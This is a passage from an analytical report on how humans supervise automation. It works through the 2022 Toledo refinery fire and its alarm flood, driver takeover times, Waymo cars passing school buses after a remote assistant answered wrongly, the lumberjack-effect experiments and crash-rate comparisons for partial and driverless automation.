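Tests should also cover the whole safety function. In reliability data from ten international oil companies, cited by the Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy, sensors accounted for 42 per cent of failures in automated control and safety systems, signal processing for 8 per cent, and valves and other actuators for 50 per cent. Setting off an alarm with a lever does not prove that the sensor will respond to a real high level or that the valve will close.

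Bypass logs cover safeguards that people disable on purpose. At a French refinery in 2005, operators bypassed a furnace's low-flow trip for a start-up and ran the furnace at very low flow for three hours. They took no other precautions and did not tell the next shift. Overheating damaged the tubes, and about a day later one broke and caught fire. A useful log records who bypassed which function, what protects the plant in the meantime and when the bypass must end. Managers can also use it to add up how long each function is bypassed. A trip bypassed for 88 hours a year is unavailable for 1 per cent of the time, which reduces protection as much as leaving it disabled after one test in 100.

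Self-diagnosing sensors shorten the time that a fault stays hidden. If a sensor reports a fraction c of its own failures and technicians repair each of those within R hours, the first term becomes

λ × [(1 − c) × T/2 + c × R]

With c at 90 per cent and repairs within three days, yearly testing gives about 0.001 instead of 0.009. The improvement depends on somebody acting on the report. In January 2009, a French refinery overfilled a petrol tank whose gauge was reading about 4 metres too low. Staff had known about the fault for eight days. The high-level alarm worked, but staff kept filling the tank. More than two hours later, the control system reported that the gauge had stopped moving during filling, and a technician went out and found petrol already in the containment basin.

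Plants therefore need a rule for known faults, such as stopping deliveries to a tank until someone finds out why its gauge sticks. Managers under pressure to keep fuel moving may be tempted to make exceptions. A car can apply a similar rule automatically by preventing the driver from switching on the automation while a sensor is blocked or misaligned.

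## Wrong actions, alarm floods and late takeovers

Sooner or later, somebody usually notices the stuck gauge or the stopped car and tries to do something about it. Wen and colleagues recorded how well this worked in the 60 accidents they compared:

| Result of human intervention | Process control | Automated driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully effective | 2 (6.7%) | 4 (13.3%) |
| Partly effective | 3 (10.0%) | 6 (20.0%) |
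| Ineffective | 25 (83.3%) | 20 (66.7%) |

People helped at least a little in 10 of the driving accidents and 5 of the process accidents. Even if the two fields did not differ, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in four.

The roles people played differ more. People were running the process directly, which Wen and colleagues call an operational role, in 40 per cent of the process accidents (12) and supervising it in 23 per cent (7). In the driving accidents the figures were 10 per cent (3) and 53 per cent (16). A split of 12 to 3 would arise by chance less than one time in 50, although the doubts about where the driving cases came from apply here too. The operational share in the process accidents may be large because operators of automated plants often take manual control during start-ups and upsets, when accidents are also more likely. The operators at Texas City, for example,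 were controlling the tower's level by hand.

### Why the success rate looks so low

Suppose a group of plants has 560 upsets over a few years. Operators stop 532 of them (95 per cent), and the other 28 become accidents. Investigators write reports on all 28 accidents and on two upsets that operators barely stopped. Human intervention is therefore fully effective in 2 of the 30 reported cases, the figure in the process column.

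If the operators were much worse and stopped only 28 of 56 upsets, there could again be 30 reports, two of narrow escapes and 28 of accidents, and the success rate would again be 6.7 per cent. The rate therefore can't be used to tell operators who stop 95 per cent of upsets from those who stop half.

The CSB investigates releases that kill or seriously injure someone or do substantial damage, so it is surprising that interventions counted as fully effective in even two of its cases. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests on accident reports, but still conclude that interventions often fail because of poor interfaces, late cues and incomplete understanding rather than incompetence. They may well be right, but this can't be established from the counts, and individual accidents are better evidence because they show what people knew when they acted.

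### Slips, mistakes and missing procedures

The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips from mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries out a different one, such as picking up the wrong drum. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. Drums that look different, or hoses that fit only one tank, prevent slips but don't help someone who has misunderstood the state of the plant. That person needs better information or a safeguard that acts without them.

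Wen and colleagues count both as "human error". The hand-mixed batch in their example was probably a slip, because the drums looked alike.

Calling an action a "procedural error" suggests that a correct procedure existed. But plant procedures cover expected situations, and an upset can easily create an unexpected one. Operators then have to improvise, and investigators later compare their actions with procedures written for a different situation.

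### The Toledo refinery fire, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at a BP-operated refinery in Oregon, Ohio, next to Toledo, killed two employees, who were brothers. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to a small misunderstanding about water the evening before.

The refinery's crude tower separates heated crude oil into lighter and heavier parts. Naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, leaves the top as vapour, condenses and collects in an overhead drum above a layer of water. Workers had replaced the drum's water-level instrument that summer. Water would now start spilling into the naphtha pipe at a reading of 69 per cent instead of 100, and nobody had told the operators. At about 7.10 p.m. a board operator partly closed the drum's water outlet to send more water to another unit. The reading climbed to 69 per cent and stopped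 there, which looked safe, while water flowed out with the naphtha.

The water raised the pressure in equipment downstream until relief valves opened. On the morning of the 20th, one valve shook its pipe so violently that outside operators, who work among the equipment, asked at 7.48 to bypass that section. The coordinator in the control room agreed at 7.55, but by then a leak had cut off access to the bypass valve. At 8.12 a small drain line broke off the pipe. The refinery shut down the unit that treats the naphtha and bypassed the gas plant that feeds it.

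The crude tower kept running, although its naphtha could now go only to storage. Its pressure rose too high 11 times during the rest of the day shift. In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or circulating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided to do neither. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night shift arrived at about 4.30 p.m. and had to work out how to run the tower in a state that their coordinator had never seen.

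| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 4.56 | A board operator starts cutting off the light crude oil, about a third of the tower's feed, to make less naphtha |
| 5.40 | The overhead drum reaches 89 per cent, up from 47 per cent about five minutes earlier |
| 5.41 | A board operator opens a valve to send naphtha to the bypassed gas plant |
| 6.09 | A tower in the gas plant overflows into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies the furnaces and boilers and normally holds gas |
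| 6.10 | The mix drum's high-level alarm sounds |
| 6.16 | A board operator asks outside operators to check the mix drum |
| 6.17 | They start draining it to the flare system, which is closed, and to a sewer for oily water |
| 6.20 | Naphtha reaches the first furnace, which gives off black smoke |
| 6.27 | The coordinator orders the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6.32 | The two brothers start draining the mix drum to the ground through small valves |
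| 6.39 | They have removed a bolted cover and are releasing more through a larger valve |
| 6.46 | The vapour cloud ignites, probably at a furnace |
| 7.04 | A board operator closes the valve to the gas plant |

The first action in the table had the opposite of its intended effect. Heavy crude automatically replaced the light crude, the tower heated up, and a surge of vapour condensed into the drum the operator had been trying to protect. The second action was an attempt to store the excess in the gas plant, which seemed to have room. The board operators feared that the overfull drum would send liquid into a compressor and shut down another unit. The day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, which the board operators did not know, and the tower filled in about 14 minutes. The bypass pipe, which normally carried only gas, was open and led to the mix drum.

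Draining the mix drum did not stop the flow of naphtha, which was entering the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, while the closed drain could remove only about 9,800. The outside operators did not know that a board operator had opened the valve. Several of them thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean the gas, and the CSB thinks the brothers may have believed this too. When they opened one of the small valves, a level reading fell to zero, which suggested that the drum was emptying. A nearby gas detector went off at 6.39, but someone had inadvertently disabled its alarm in the control room.

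The refinery's procedure for draining equipment prohibited draining anything to the ground. The refinery had no procedure for a mix drum full of liquid. A coder could reasonably label this a procedural error, but the label would leave out nearly everything that explains why it happened.

Refinery policy gave every employee the right to halt unsafe work, and qualified operators could shut down a unit. But one board operator told investigators that he had considered the evening a "normal upset", and people do not use emergency powers when they think an upset is normal. The CSB calls the right to halt work a last resort and recommends automatic safeguards. An interlock could have closed the gas plant valve when the tower filled. The designers had considered one, but may have dropped it in 2016 because in their review they did not foresee an overflow into the mix drum.

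Operators had dealt with almost the same overflow in November 2019. They opened the same valve to relieve the same drum, and naphtha reached the mix drum by the same route. That time they cut the flow before any liquid reached the furnaces, and drained the drum without releasing anything to the ground. The refinery's investigation led to changes only in a different part of the gas plant, where a pipe system had plugged. If there had been no fire in 2022, the CSB would probably never have written about the operators' success in 2019.

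### Fifty-two alarms every ten minutes

Between 6.50 a.m. and 6.49 p.m. on the day of the fire, the control system recorded 3,712 alarms at the console that covered the crude tower, the gas plant and the mix drum. That is 719 minutes, or about 72 periods of ten minutes, so the average was

3,712 / 71.9 ≈ 52 alarms every ten minutes

or one every 12 seconds. The industry's usual threshold for an alarm flood is ten in ten minutes, which gives the operator a minute for each. The rate was below the threshold in only two of the ten-minute periods between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. One person normally staffed the console.

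If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, check the relevant screen and respond, they can deal with 20 alarms in ten minutes. If 52 arrive every ten minutes, the backlog grows by 32 each time and reaches 192 after an hour, so the operator has to choose which alarms to ignore. Colour-coded priorities help, but the mix drum's alarm already had high priority, and the board operator still took about six minutes to call the outside operators. Fifty-five alarms sounded between 6.10 and 6.17.

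The flood of alarms also hid the best clue, an alarm for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum. From 5.30 to 6.45 p.m. the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and the six most frequent sources produced nearly half of them. The high-flow alarm was the most frequent and sounded 22 times in one minute at 6.30, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. By then a board operator had temporarily hidden, or "shelved", the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower.

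Monthly statistics gave little warning of the alarm flood at Toledo. The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA 18.2, recommends that a console spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a console can meet the target even if one operator spends almost a whole shift in flood. The Toledo console was in flood 0.18 per cent of the time in January 2022 and 0.30 per cent in February, both well within the target. On the day of the fire the figure was 69 per cent. EEMUA, a British-based industry association, gives guidance for the period just after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with, and expects operators to abandon the alarm system above 100. On the evening of the fire the rate peaked at 281 alarms in ten minutes.

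### Alarm rationalisation

Engineers reduce the alarm load by reviewing every alarm in a plant, a process called alarm rationalisation. For each one, they ask what has gone wrong when it sounds, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it, and what will happen if nobody responds. They then remove the alarms that require no action and set the limits and priorities of the rest.

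The example tank's alarm at 80 per cent is easily justified. The operator must stop the inflow and has half an hour to do so before the trip at 95 per cent. If the operator doesn't act and the trip fails, the tank could overflow. A planned pump start requires no action, so it should be recorded in a log instead of triggering an alarm. Engineers would delete a second tank alarm at 79 per cent because it would require the same action as the first.

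Other methods control how the remaining alarms sound:

- A deadband stops an alarm from resetting until the reading is clearly back to normal. If the level wobbles between 79.5 and 80.5 per cent, a simple alarm at 80 sounds on every upward wobble. With a 2-point deadband it sounds once, and cannot sound again until the level has dropped below 78.
- A delay makes the alarm wait, perhaps for ten seconds, to see whether the problem goes away.
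- State-based alarming switches off alarms that mean nothing in the plant's current state, such as low flow in a unit that is shut down.

The CSB thinks that fuller use of deadbands and delays would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable. These measures would have removed many of the repeated alarms, but probably wouldn't have prevented the flood. Even if each of the 203 sources had sounded only once between 5.30 and 6.45, the operators would still have had an average of 27 alarms every ten minutes. The gas plant was officially on bypass that evening, so state-based alarming that silenced alarms in bypassed units might have silenced the most important ones.

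The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, issued a new alarm policy in June 2023. It covered automatic suppression of irrelevant alarms after a major event, but still measured alarm floods only by the month. The CSB asked for targets that would apply to a single upset. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company now measures floods daily as well as monthly and tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Its process control team reviews each case and decides what to change. The company has also rationalised its alarms. The CSB says this has significantly improved the crude tower's console, but gives no figures. The CSB accepted the work as complete in December 2024.

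The company also changed the equipment. The mix drum now drains automatically to the flare system, and a new alarm compares the readings from its two level instruments, which differ when the liquid is naphtha instead of amine and water. A stop on the gas plant valve limits the flow to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the drum's closed drain could carry in 2022. The automatic drain and the valve stop probably do more to prevent a repeat of the accident than better alarms could, because they work even if the operator is overwhelmed.

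### Four steps in a takeover

In Toledo, 28 minutes passed between the opening of the gas plant valve and the overflow into the mix drum. Drivers rarely have half a minute. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the person at the wheel reads a message, and the car detects a crash ahead that it cannot handle. The takeover then has four steps:

1. Noticing: the driver hears the request and looks up.
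2. Understanding: the driver works out what is blocking the road and where the other vehicles are.
3. Deciding: the driver chooses between braking and changing lanes.
4. Acting: the driver's hands and feet reach the controls, and the car responds.

The steps can overlap or happen out of order. A driver can grab the wheel within a second or two of a request, before knowing which lane is blocked. At Level 2 there may be no request, so a driver who is looking elsewhere may not complete even the first step, as in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash.

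*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, although the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device such as a phone, and faster if they had already practised a takeover, if the request used sound or vibration, or if the situation was more urgent.

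This last result makes the 2.7 seconds hard to interpret, because the average partly reflects how urgent the researchers made their scenarios. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people with nothing else to do and 6.1 for people who were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average will give the slowest drivers too little time.

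Drivers can take over quickly and still respond badly. In *Take Over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds of warning. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally reacted worse. Most studies measure takeover time only up to the first push on the brake or turn of the wheel, so a swerve into an occupied lane counts as a completed takeover.

Later work on Level 3 has examined where drivers look as well as how fast they react. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests*, took 30 people onto public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. When prompted to take over, they tended to look at the instrument panel, where the message appeared, instead of the road. Their attention to the road took more than 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. Steering took longer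 to recover in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to hold their lane steadily.

At 75 mph a car covers 110 feet (33.5 metres) a second:

| Stage | Time | Distance at 75 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average takeover, pooled studies | 2.7 s | 300 ft (90 m) |
| Median takeover without an emergency, nothing else to do | 4.6 s | 510 ft (150 m) |
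| Median takeover without an emergency, reading | 6.1 s | 670 ft (200 m) |
| Attention to the road back to normal | 15 s | 1,650 ft (500 m) |
| Steady steering | 35–40 s | 3,850–4,400 ft (1.2–1.3 km) |

Hard braking from 75 mph takes roughly another 80 metres. A driver with an average takeover time therefore needs about 170 metres to stop for a stationary car, and one who takes 6.1 seconds needs about 280.

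Level 3 cars avoid some of this by continuing to drive. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins to stop by itself. Level 2 drivers have no such allowance. A car at 75 mph travels 1,100 feet in ten seconds, which is longer than most of the measured takeovers took but shorter than the slowest. If a driver takes 26 seconds, the car may already be stopping in its lane, which is better than a collision but still dangerous on a motorway.

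### Too much information or too little

The board operators in Toledo had the authority to stop the overflow by closing one valve, but they had to work out which one while an alarm sounded every few seconds. A Level 2 driver also has the authority to act, but little time and too little information. The driver learns from a chime and a steering-wheel icon that they must take over, but not that a car has stopped in the centre lane.

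The remedies for plants and cars are therefore opposite. For plants, Wen and colleagues recommend grouping and prioritising alarms so that operators see fewer signals and each suggests an action. For cars, they recommend warnings that build up in stages and use sight, sound and touch, along with displays of what the system intends to do and how confident it is. These ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them. A confidence display could also give a driver one more thing to read with only three seconds left. It would probably be more useful earlier, when the driver has nothing urgent to do.

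### The school bus in Austin

Driverless cars do not need anyone to take over, but some use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car advice on request without steering it. This person may have more time than a driver, but sees only what the car sends.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped at about 7.55 a.m. to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals. The car, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while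 the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

The car had already done the right thing, and the human answer undid it. A simple calculation shows why one such answer should not be enough. Suppose the car's own software puts the chance that the signals are active at 95 per cent, and remote assistants answer this kind of question correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

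(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28 per cent

Even with this very reliable assistant, the car would have more than a one-in-four chance of illegally passing a bus that is loading children. These figures are invented, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's level of certainty or describe what the assistant could see. But a wrong "no" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "yes" delays a car for a minute. Waymo could have its cars wait for a second opinion, or stay stopped while their own cameras detect a stop arm.

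Waymo cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, a software release from August 2025 could cause a car that had stopped for a bus to classify itself as being in the bus's way and move off. This could happen without any human mistake. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. The January case came after the update and involved a wrong answer from a person, so the update could not have been expected to prevent it.

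Both federal inquiries remain open. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the January incident and is examining similar ones in Austin, including one on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). When the investigation began, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which points to early 2027 (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the software update worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo had finished installing the update (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March (The Straits Times,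 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Even if most of the incidents came after the update, their rate may have fallen. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year passed between the update and the new query. If there were 12 incidents before the update and 13 after it, for example, the rate would have fallen from about six a month to little more than one. Neither agency has said how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining problem lies in the software and how much in the advice it receives.

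## Whether more automation makes human failure more likely

Engineers often respond to a missed alarm or a late takeover by automating more of the work. Many human-factors researchers predict that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens the person's response when the automation fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The prediction restates Bainbridge's ironies in a form that experiments can test.

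### What counts as more automation

The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting the machine does instead of the human. Suppose the inlet valve of the example tank sticks open. A system with little automation might only highlight the rising level on the operator's screen. A more automated system would also identify the stuck valve, one with still more automation would recommend stopping the feed pump, and one with the most would stop the pump itself.

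Researchers cannot always say which of two designs is more automated. For example, one program might make a full diagnosis and leave the decision to the operator, while another makes a rough diagnosis and recommends an action.

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to deal with an upset using a simple aid, or 20 if the aid fails. With a more automated aid, the operator needs 6 minutes, or 60 if it fails. The more automated aid saves 4 minutes when it works and adds 40 when it fails, so it is quicker on average if it fails less than one time in 11. But if a tank overflows after 30 minutes, the average hardly matters, because every failure of the more automated aid ends in an overflow, while an operator whose simple aid fails still has time to prevent one.

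### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers instead ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation brings a higher score, −1 if every step brings a lower one, and around 0 if there is no pattern.

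| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |

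All five averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is much stronger for the benefits in routine work than for the harm after a failure. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which do not allow for the possibility that more automation helps people after a failure. Two-sided tests would double them, and only the first row would then meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The rankings also do not show how large the effects are, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34 per cent worse.

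The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing aids that only inform people with aids that choose or carry out an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, and recommended keeping operators involved in deciding and acting wherever they may have to recover manually. This advice is sensible, but the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both co-written by Onnasch and Manzey.

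Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Only three used experts in the task, too few to show whether experience protects people.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. The data appear to come from a 2002 experiment at the Halden research project in Norway, one of four that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) discuss in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

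Eight crews of three each worked through four scenarios. They carried out the procedures manually in one condition, and in the other three a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work. Each scenario had three phases:

1. The crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, much like the one at Three Mile Island.
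2. A disturbance, such as a leak, brought the relief system into use.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again. The crew was supposed to close a second valve in line with the stuck one as soon as possible.

The degree of automation made no significant difference to how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the fault, or to their workload. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness improved with more automation. But the operators reported more trouble carrying out the procedures and poorer cooperation with the automation as its degree increased.

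### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the Halden study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what people do when their automation breaks down or misleads them. In Halden the valve failed, but the procedure system did not. A working aid may well help a crew find a stuck valve, and a more automated one may help more. This objection is strong but not decisive. The stuck valve prevented the procedure system from going on to its next step, so the crew lost some of the system's help. Also, in many accidents the automation works as designed until something it depends on fails, as the level instrument did in Texas City.

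The objection to the measure of awareness is harder to answer. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked this second kind of knowledge. Wickens and colleagues also argue that the complaints of the operators in the experiment deserved more weight, and that the experiment tested only half of the trade-off because it did not measure routine performance.

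They also doubted that eight crews were enough. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably replied that the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70) when they added data from two more scenarios. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, but that figure holds only for effects of the size they assumed. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they kept their conclusion that the lumberjack effect lacks support in complex work.

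Every scenario also contained a stuck relief valve, so crews may have half expected the fault after the first scenario. Even so, some crews never worked out that they should close the second valve.

The other Halden studies in the 2018 talk support the same conclusion, but none is strong evidence. In an earlier test of automated procedures, people did routine work more efficiently with more automation and handled failures no worse. The statistics imply that only six people took part, and the talk describes them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. In 17 of 144 cases, the researchers judged that operators had probably lost track of the process, but after experts reviewed those cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

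For a third study, from 1998, experts classified six realistic scenarios by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices had done. They could get almost any ranking, depending on whether they measured the number of automatic actions, how long these lasted or how much the operators did by hand. If nobody can say which of two plants is more automated, nobody can use a law about the degree of automation to predict which will have more trouble.

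### What training and realism change

Unlike a student alone at a computer, the members of a licensed crew can correct one another, follow written procedures and draw on years of training in how the plant behaves, all of which should soften the effect of an automation failure. But realistic scenarios also vary much more than laboratory tasks, which makes a real effect harder to detect. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results cannot simply be scaled up. They may be right, but then it would also be hard to generalise from one nuclear simulator to a refinery.

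Experiments with novices therefore give the lumberjack effect fair support, mainly for aids that choose the action, but it remains unproven among trained crews. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work. These experiments do not give a plant manager good reason to reject a useful controller, or to assume that experienced operators are unaffected.

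Later work suggests that what people use automation for may matter more than its degree. In an air-traffic simulation published in 2025, 192 people worked with automation that failed only once. Some had an aid that highlighted aircraft on course to come too close and left them to resolve the conflict, and others had one that resolved conflicts itself. The share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting, apparently because people had stopped looking at aircraft that were not highlighted. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite, because people with highlighting were still making the decisions. People who had both aids noticed when only the more automated one failed, and did so about 24 seconds sooner than people who had that aid alone. Board operators depend on alarms in much the same way, so an alarm that fails to sound can do great harm even if it leaves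 every decision to them.

Drivers are more like the students in these experiments than like nuclear crews, because they are usually alone and few have had any training with the automation. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorated with either kind of automation if they were also doing something else. They may not notice the decline. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers but overestimated their own awareness.

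### Partial automation and emergency braking

Crash records can show whether the benefits of Level 2 (partial) automation outweigh its risks. Automatic emergency braking is the natural comparison, because most cars with Level 2 also have it. Unlike Level 2, it acts only when a collision is close, so the driver keeps driving.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, used police reports from 17 US states to compare the crash rates of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with different equipment. IIHS (2024), where she works, gives the results for crashes in which the Nissan ran into the vehicle ahead:

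| Equipment | Crash rate compared with no crash-avoidance system |
| --- | --- |
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| Partial automation as well | 62% lower |

On these figures, cars with partial automation had about a quarter fewer such crashes than cars with emergency braking alone (38 for every 51). Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. If the automation had been preventing the crashes, the advantage should have largely disappeared on those roads, but it was about the same. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains it. Headlights are one candidate, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better ones, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

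Partial automation also had no significant effect on how often BMWs from 2013 to 2017 drifted out of their lane and crashed. Insurance claims for damage to other people's property were 8 per cent lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and 13 per cent lower for BMWs with them. Partial automation brought no significant further reduction for either. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between those with and without the company's hands-free system.

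These results don't rule out a benefit from partial automation, because the records show which cars had the system but not whether it was on. If the system cut crashes by 20 per cent while in use, and drivers used it for 30 per cent of their motorway miles, the crash rate of the equipped cars would fall by only 6 per cent. A study of this kind could easily miss a decrease that small, or a similarly small increase. Cicchino cites one encouraging field study, in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with the hands-free system engaged than without it in similar conditions. The cars in her own study are old, and newer systems may do better or may encourage drivers to look away for longer.

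Carmakers' comparisons need particular care because drivers use these systems mostly on the safest roads. In 2021, US interstates carried 26 per cent of all miles driven but had only 10 per cent of the crashes, so crashes were about 3.2 times as frequent per mile on other roads. A system that had no effect, but that people used only on interstates, would appear to cut crashes by more than two-thirds compared with driving on other roads. Cicchino reports that the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank when a researcher adjusted Tesla's published figures for the amount of motorway driving.

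The claims data come from insurers that cover 85 per cent of US private passenger vehicles, and the carmakers supplied the lists of equipment. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Safety watchdog driving assists are helpful not safer*, car insurers fund IIHS because they want accidents to be rare and minor. They would gain from any feature that reduced claims, so they have no obvious motive to play down the benefits of partial automation. At the March 2026 hearing on the Ford crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy also called hands-free systems mainly a convenience and said that emergency braking had proved effective at reducing deaths, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

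Automatic emergency braking also shows a weakness in ranking systems by their degree of automation. It ranks at the top of the scale because it senses, interprets, decides and acts without the driver for a second or two, but the driver still does all the ordinary driving. The likelihood of human failure may depend more on how long the machine is in charge, and what the person does during that time, than on how many stages are automated.

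### Cars without a supervisor

The evidence for driverless cars is much more favourable. In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers over the same distance. This is more persuasive than a claim from Waymo itself, because IIHS is funded by insurers.

Any such comparison depends on the number of miles driven, which usually has to come from the companies themselves. It must also cover similar roads, because a fleet that works mainly in cities meets more junctions and pedestrians, and less high-speed traffic, than the average driver.

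The crashes being compared must also be of the same kind. A driverless fleet records nearly every bump, while people often settle small ones without calling the police. Suppose people have 10 crashes per million miles, of which the police record 6, and a driverless fleet has 4 and reports them all. The fleet would appear to have a third fewer crashes, when it actually has 60 per cent fewer. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting only crashes serious enough to be recorded either way, such as those in which an airbag opens.

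The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted people. This average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, since those people are on its roads. A careful driver might want to know how the cars compare with attentive drivers, but this is hard to work out. IIHS found in August 2026 that police usually fail to note a driver's phone use in crash reports.

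Deaths are so rare that comparing death rates requires much more driving. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. Even if its true rate were 68 per cent lower, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one death over that distance, and would then need to drive further. A fleet with a lower crash rate will probably have fewer deaths too, but this isn't guaranteed, because the remaining crashes could be unusually severe.

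The 68 per cent figure does not contradict the lumberjack effect, which describes how people respond when automation fails. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to respond. People can still fail elsewhere in the system, for instance by misaligning a sensor or giving a wrong answer through remote assistance.

### Supporting the supervisor or removing the role

The evidence suggests two policies. Designers can keep the human supervisor and give that person better support through practice, clearer displays and time to act, or they can remove the supervising role once the machine no longer needs it.

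A simple calculation shows why a half-finished version of the second policy can be dangerous. Suppose a car's automation makes a dangerous error every so often and the driver catches most of them:

| Dangerous errors by the automation | Share the driver catches | Errors nobody catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in 100 hours | 99% | One in 10,000 hours |
| One in 1,000 hours | 99% | One in 100,000 hours |
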